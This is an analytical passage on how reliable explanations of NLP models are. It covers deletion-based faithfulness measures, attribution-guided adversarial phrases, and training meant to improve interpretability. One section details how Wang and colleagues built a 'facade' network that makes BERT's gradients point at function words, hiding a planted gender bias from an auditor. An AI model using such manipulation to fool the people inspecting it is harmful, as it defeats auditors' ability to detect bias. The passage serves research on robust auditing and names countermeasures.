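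After counterfactual training, confidence on the best SNLI fragments was 14 or 15 points lower than on full texts. Random fragments had not helped in Feng and colleagues' entropy regularization, but here training on them lowered the model's confidence on searched fragments. On BoolQ, sufficiency changed little, while comprehensiveness fell by as much as 25 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that the better-looking values for ordinary models are partly an artefact, because a model's confidence is easier to push to an extreme with kinds of input that were not in its training data.

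These results show that unfamiliar inputs strongly affect the measures, but they are less direct evidence about the role of random starting weights, which Hase and colleagues say needs further study. The remedy also changes the model, so someone who has to explain the decisions of a classifier already in use would get explanations of its retrained replacement.

### Gradients that a developer can alter

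Gradient-based explanations don't require deleting words, because gradients measure how the output responds to tiny changes around the original text. But Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* that a developer can change a model's gradients while barely changing its predictions. Their motivating example was a company that wants to hide a bias from an auditor who can inspect its model.

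1. They trained a small extra network, which they call a facade, to have large gradients at chosen words, for example at common function words such as "the" and "of". A second term in the training objective rewarded high entropy, so that the facade gave nearly equal scores to all labels.
2. They added the facade's outputs to those of an ordinary BERT classifier. Because the facade favoured no label, BERT still determined the prediction.
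3. They combined the weights of the two networks layer by layer, so that the result had the size of a larger standard BERT and ran with the usual code.

A function can have a steep slope even though its value hardly changes. The function 0.001 sin(10,000x) stays between -0.001 and 0.001, but its slope, 10 cos(10,000x), reaches 10. If the original model has a slope of 1 at some point, adding this function can raise the slope there to 11 while changing the output by at most 0.001.

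The merged models agreed with the originals on 99% of sentiment predictions and 98% of entailment predictions. Accuracy fell by half a point or less on these tasks, but the F1 score on SQuAD fell from 85.2 to 83.3. The next table shows how often the word with the highest attribution was a function word, before and after the merger. In the table's last task, the model decides from a biography whether a person is a surgeon or a physician.

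| Task | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 13.9% → 97.2% | 12.5% → 95.5% | 10.0% → 10.0% |
| Entailment | 5.1% → 79.2% | 4.9% → 72.1% | 4.0% → 3.9% |
| Reading comprehension | 12.1% → 40.8% | 12.8% → 40.3% | 7.9% → 13.6% |
| Surgeon or physician | 2.9% → 87.9% | 1.9% → 78.9% | 2.9% → 6.7% |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several slightly noisy copies of the input, which gave almost no protection. Integrated Gradients follows a straight path from an uninformative baseline x′, such as a text whose embeddings are all zero, to the real input x. The score for input number i is

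(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the total change in the output along the path. This makes the method hard to fool with a facade, because a steep but nearly flat function such as the sine above contributes almost nothing to the total.

Integrated Gradients also corrects the error in the toy sentiment model. Along the path from no words to all three, the gradient for "wonderful" falls steadily from 0.40 to 0, so its score is the average, 0.20. "Moving" also gets 0.20 and "film" gets 0.05, and the three scores add up to the rise in confidence from 0.50 to 0.95. However, the points along the path are mixtures of embeddings that correspond to no text, so the problem of unfamiliar inputs remains. The method can also fail under a stronger attack. When Wang and colleagues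 also trained the original sentiment model to have small gradients, function words ranked first in 46.7% of cases.

For the biography task, Wang and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the training data to give the model a strong gender bias. Under the plain gradient, pronouns such as "he" and "her" scored 15.2% above the average word. Wang and colleagues then merged the model with a facade they had trained for sentiment, which they reused without any new training. After the merger, the pronouns scored 55.9% below average, so an auditor using this method would have missed the bias. Under Integrated Gradients, the pronouns still scored 53.9% above average.

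The manipulation also affects the tools for finding adversarial inputs. After the merger, function words made up 61.5% of the words left by input reduction in sentiment analysis, up from 21.7%. HotFlip swapped function words first, so it needed more swaps to change the label. These results alone could mislead someone into thinking that the model was robust or that it based its decisions on "the".

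Accurate predictions are no evidence that a model's gradients are informative, though Wang and colleagues created their misleading gradients on purpose, so their work doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. An auditor can check a word's gradient score by deleting the word and running the model again. This check confirmed the gradient-based choices in the 2018 input reduction experiments, so the fragments found there are not an artefact of the gradient estimate. Wang and colleagues recommend using several explanation methods that differ as much as possible. LIME, for example, uses only the model's outputs, so false gradients don't affect it, but other researchers have made it give misleading explanations in other ways.

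### Attributions that predicted attacks

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) used Integrated Gradients in *Did the Model Understand the Question?* to find out which question words three models relied on, and then designed attacks to exploit that reliance. Attributions would be useless for planning such attacks if they were mostly noise.

Among other models, Mudrakarta and colleagues tested the visual question answering model that Feng and colleagues had used. The words that most often received the highest attribution included "color", "many", "what" and "how", while informative nouns often scored close to zero. When they deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, the model still reached more than half of its original accuracy. Much of that came from the pictures, since the model reached 44.3% of its original accuracy with empty questions. They also replaced the subject of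 each question with an unrelated noun that tended to receive low attribution, such as "childhood" or "copyrights". The model kept its answer for 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

They then wrote meaningless opening phrases from high-attribution words and compared them with phrases made of words the model seemed to ignore. The model's original accuracy was 61.1%.

| Phrase added before the question | Attribution of its words | Accuracy with the phrase |
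|---|---|---|
| what is the answer to | high | 31.7% |
| in not many words | high | 32.5% |
| in not a lot of words | high | 35.5% |
| answer this for me | low | 49.8% |
| tell me | low | 51.3% |
| answer this | low | 55.7% |

The damaging phrases are longer on average, but length doesn't fully explain their effect, because "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words and the model's accuracy differs by 17 points between them. When a question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly with each of the three phrases of a kind, accuracy was 19% with the high-attribution phrases and 46.9% with the others. The same approach worked on a model that answers questions about tables. Phrases containing high-attribution words lowered its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, while phrases with low-attribution words lowered it only to 27.1%.

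Mudrakarta and colleagues tried to predict which of Jia and Liang's misleading sentences would make a reading comprehension model answer incorrectly. They took 1,000 cases that the model had originally answered correctly, and the added sentence caused an error in 508 of them. They reasoned that a sentence would be less likely to work if it lacked a high-attribution noun or adjective from the question. Among the sentences that lacked such a word, 63% failed to cause an error, compared with 40% of the rest.

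These percentages and the total of 492 failures imply groups of about 400 and 600 cases, so the difference is far too large to be chance. Yet predicting failure for the first group and success for the second would be right only 61% of the time, compared with 51% for always predicting success. The comparison also doesn't control for shared wording. A sentence that omits an important noun may share fewer words with the question overall, and Jia and Liang had already linked success to shared wording. Isolating the value of the attributions would require comparing these sentences with others that omit an equally informative word with a low attribution score.

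Mudrakarta and colleagues repaired some of the failed attacks by putting the important noun back. In one case, the question was where Victoria ranks in Australia, and "Australia" had a high attribution. An added sentence about Adelaide ranking seventh in New Zealand did not fool the model, but a version with "Australia" did. The repaired sentence also came before the paragraph instead of after it, which could have helped it succeed. The phrase experiments are better controlled than this repair, and they are good evidence that the scores held real information about these models. The scores did not have to be right for every question to be useful, because the attackers looked for words that scored highly across many questions.

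### Training that claims to improve explanations

Three papers from 2021 and 2022 report that a change in training makes models easier to explain. Each measures this differently, on networks roughly BERT's size or smaller.

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, trained models on adversarial examples from A2T, a word-swapping attack designed to be fast enough to use during training. To test the effect on explanations, they ranked the words of 1,000 test texts with LIME, deleted up to ten of the top words, and averaged the drop in the model's confidence in the correct label. A larger drop suggests that LIME found words that mattered. The table gives some of their results in percentage points.

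| Model and training | IMDB | MR | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 7.78 | 33.43 | 12.78 |
| BERT, with A2T examples | 10.74 | 34.25 | 13.18 |
| BERT, with texts translated to German and back | 6.02 | 0.39 | 11.10 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 0.35 | 0.01 | −1.09 |
| RoBERTa, with A2T examples | 0.43 | 0.45 | −1.01 |

Adversarial training raised the value in all six comparisons, but only BERT's gain on IMDB was more than a point. Some of the other values are hard to believe. MR sentences have about 20 words, and removing up to ten of the most important words supposedly left RoBERTa's average confidence unchanged. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, a RoBERTa model changed its label on three in ten MNLI hypotheses when they lost the least important half of their words. Yoo and Qi suggest that RoBERTa may be less interpretable than BERT. A measurement error seems at least as likely,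 especially since BERT's value on MR also collapsed to 0.39 when the extra training texts were ordinary paraphrases.

The measure is also a deletion test, so it has the weakness that Hase and colleagues describe. A larger drop could mean either that LIME found the right words or that the retrained model reacts more strongly to broken text.

In *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, Chen and Ji (2022) wanted models to give the same answer to two similar texts for the same reasons. In their example, a model labels a positive film review correctly before and after an attack, but relies on "clever" in the original and on "cinema" in the altered version. The correct answer to the altered text is partly luck, and another attack that exploits the model's reliance on "cinema" succeeds.

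Chen and Ji's method, FLAT, learns an importance score between 0 and 1 for each word in the vocabulary and multiplies the word's embedding by that score. During adversarial training, an extra loss term pushes the scores of a replaced word and its substitute closer together. Chen and Ji then used Kendall's tau to compare the Integrated Gradients word rankings of the original and altered texts. Kendall's tau is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They also measured how many of the top five words were the same, counting synonyms as identical.

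For BERT on film-review sentences under TextFooler's attack, tau was 0.35 after ordinary training, 0.33 after normal adversarial training and 0.44 with FLAT. The two rankings agreed on about 68%, 67% and 72% of word pairs, respectively, and their top five words overlapped by 56%, 56% and 64%. Normal adversarial training did not improve consistency here, and it made consistency worse in some other cases. FLAT improved it in nearly every setting, and results with LIME were similar.

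FLAT's higher consistency is partly a result of its design. It gives each word a fixed weight regardless of context and makes the weights of synonyms similar, so attributions for the two texts should become more alike. Chen and Ji also explicitly set aside whether the attribution methods can be trusted, so faithfulness remains untested. Consistency isn't always desirable, since a faithful explanation may need to change when swapping a word flips the label. A model that flips less often could also score higher on consistency for that reason alone.

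The accuracy results are more independent evidence that FLAT changed the models. Under the same attack, BERT's accuracy was 4.7% after ordinary training, 5.6% after normal adversarial training and 12.4% with FLAT. For a convolutional network, the corresponding figures were 2.0%, 2.5% and 37.1%. These results show greater robustness, but not that people reading the heatmaps would understand the models better.

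Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the Inconsistency Between Word Saliency and Model Confidence*, started from a mismatch between words' gradient scores and the effect of deleting those words. They trained an LSTM on AG's News, ranked the words of each test article by gradient, and deleted either the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked words. Both deletions had almost the same effect on the model's confidence. Confidence mostly stayed above 0.8 even after they deleted 15 supposedly important words, which was about a third of the text in many articles.

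The proposed remedy is pathological contrastive training. For each training text, the program computes a gradient score for each word, then makes some copies without the lowest-scoring words and others without the highest-scoring words. An added loss term pulls the original text's vector towards the vectors of the copies that lost unimportant words and away from those of the copies that lost important ones. After this training, deleting important words lowered the model's confidence noticeably, while deleting unimportant words changed it only slightly.

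The added loss term trains the model to do this, so success on this measure is expected. The gradient scores do predict the effect of deleting words better, which is a real improvement in one kind of faithfulness. But the rankings used in training come from the model itself. If the model gives a high score to an irrelevant word, training can make its predictions depend more on that word, and the explanation then becomes accurate because the model has changed to fit it.

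Zhan and colleagues also count how many unimportant words a program can delete before the label changes, and treat a higher number as a sign of an interpretable model. Feng and colleagues used nearly the same measure but counted it as a success when the deletions stopped sooner. Both readings can be reasonable at different points in the process. A model should keep its label while the program deletes irrelevant words, and lose confidence once the remaining words no longer support an answer. The number of deletions can't show when that point is reached, so interpreting it requires a separate judgement, usually from people, about what the shortened text still says.
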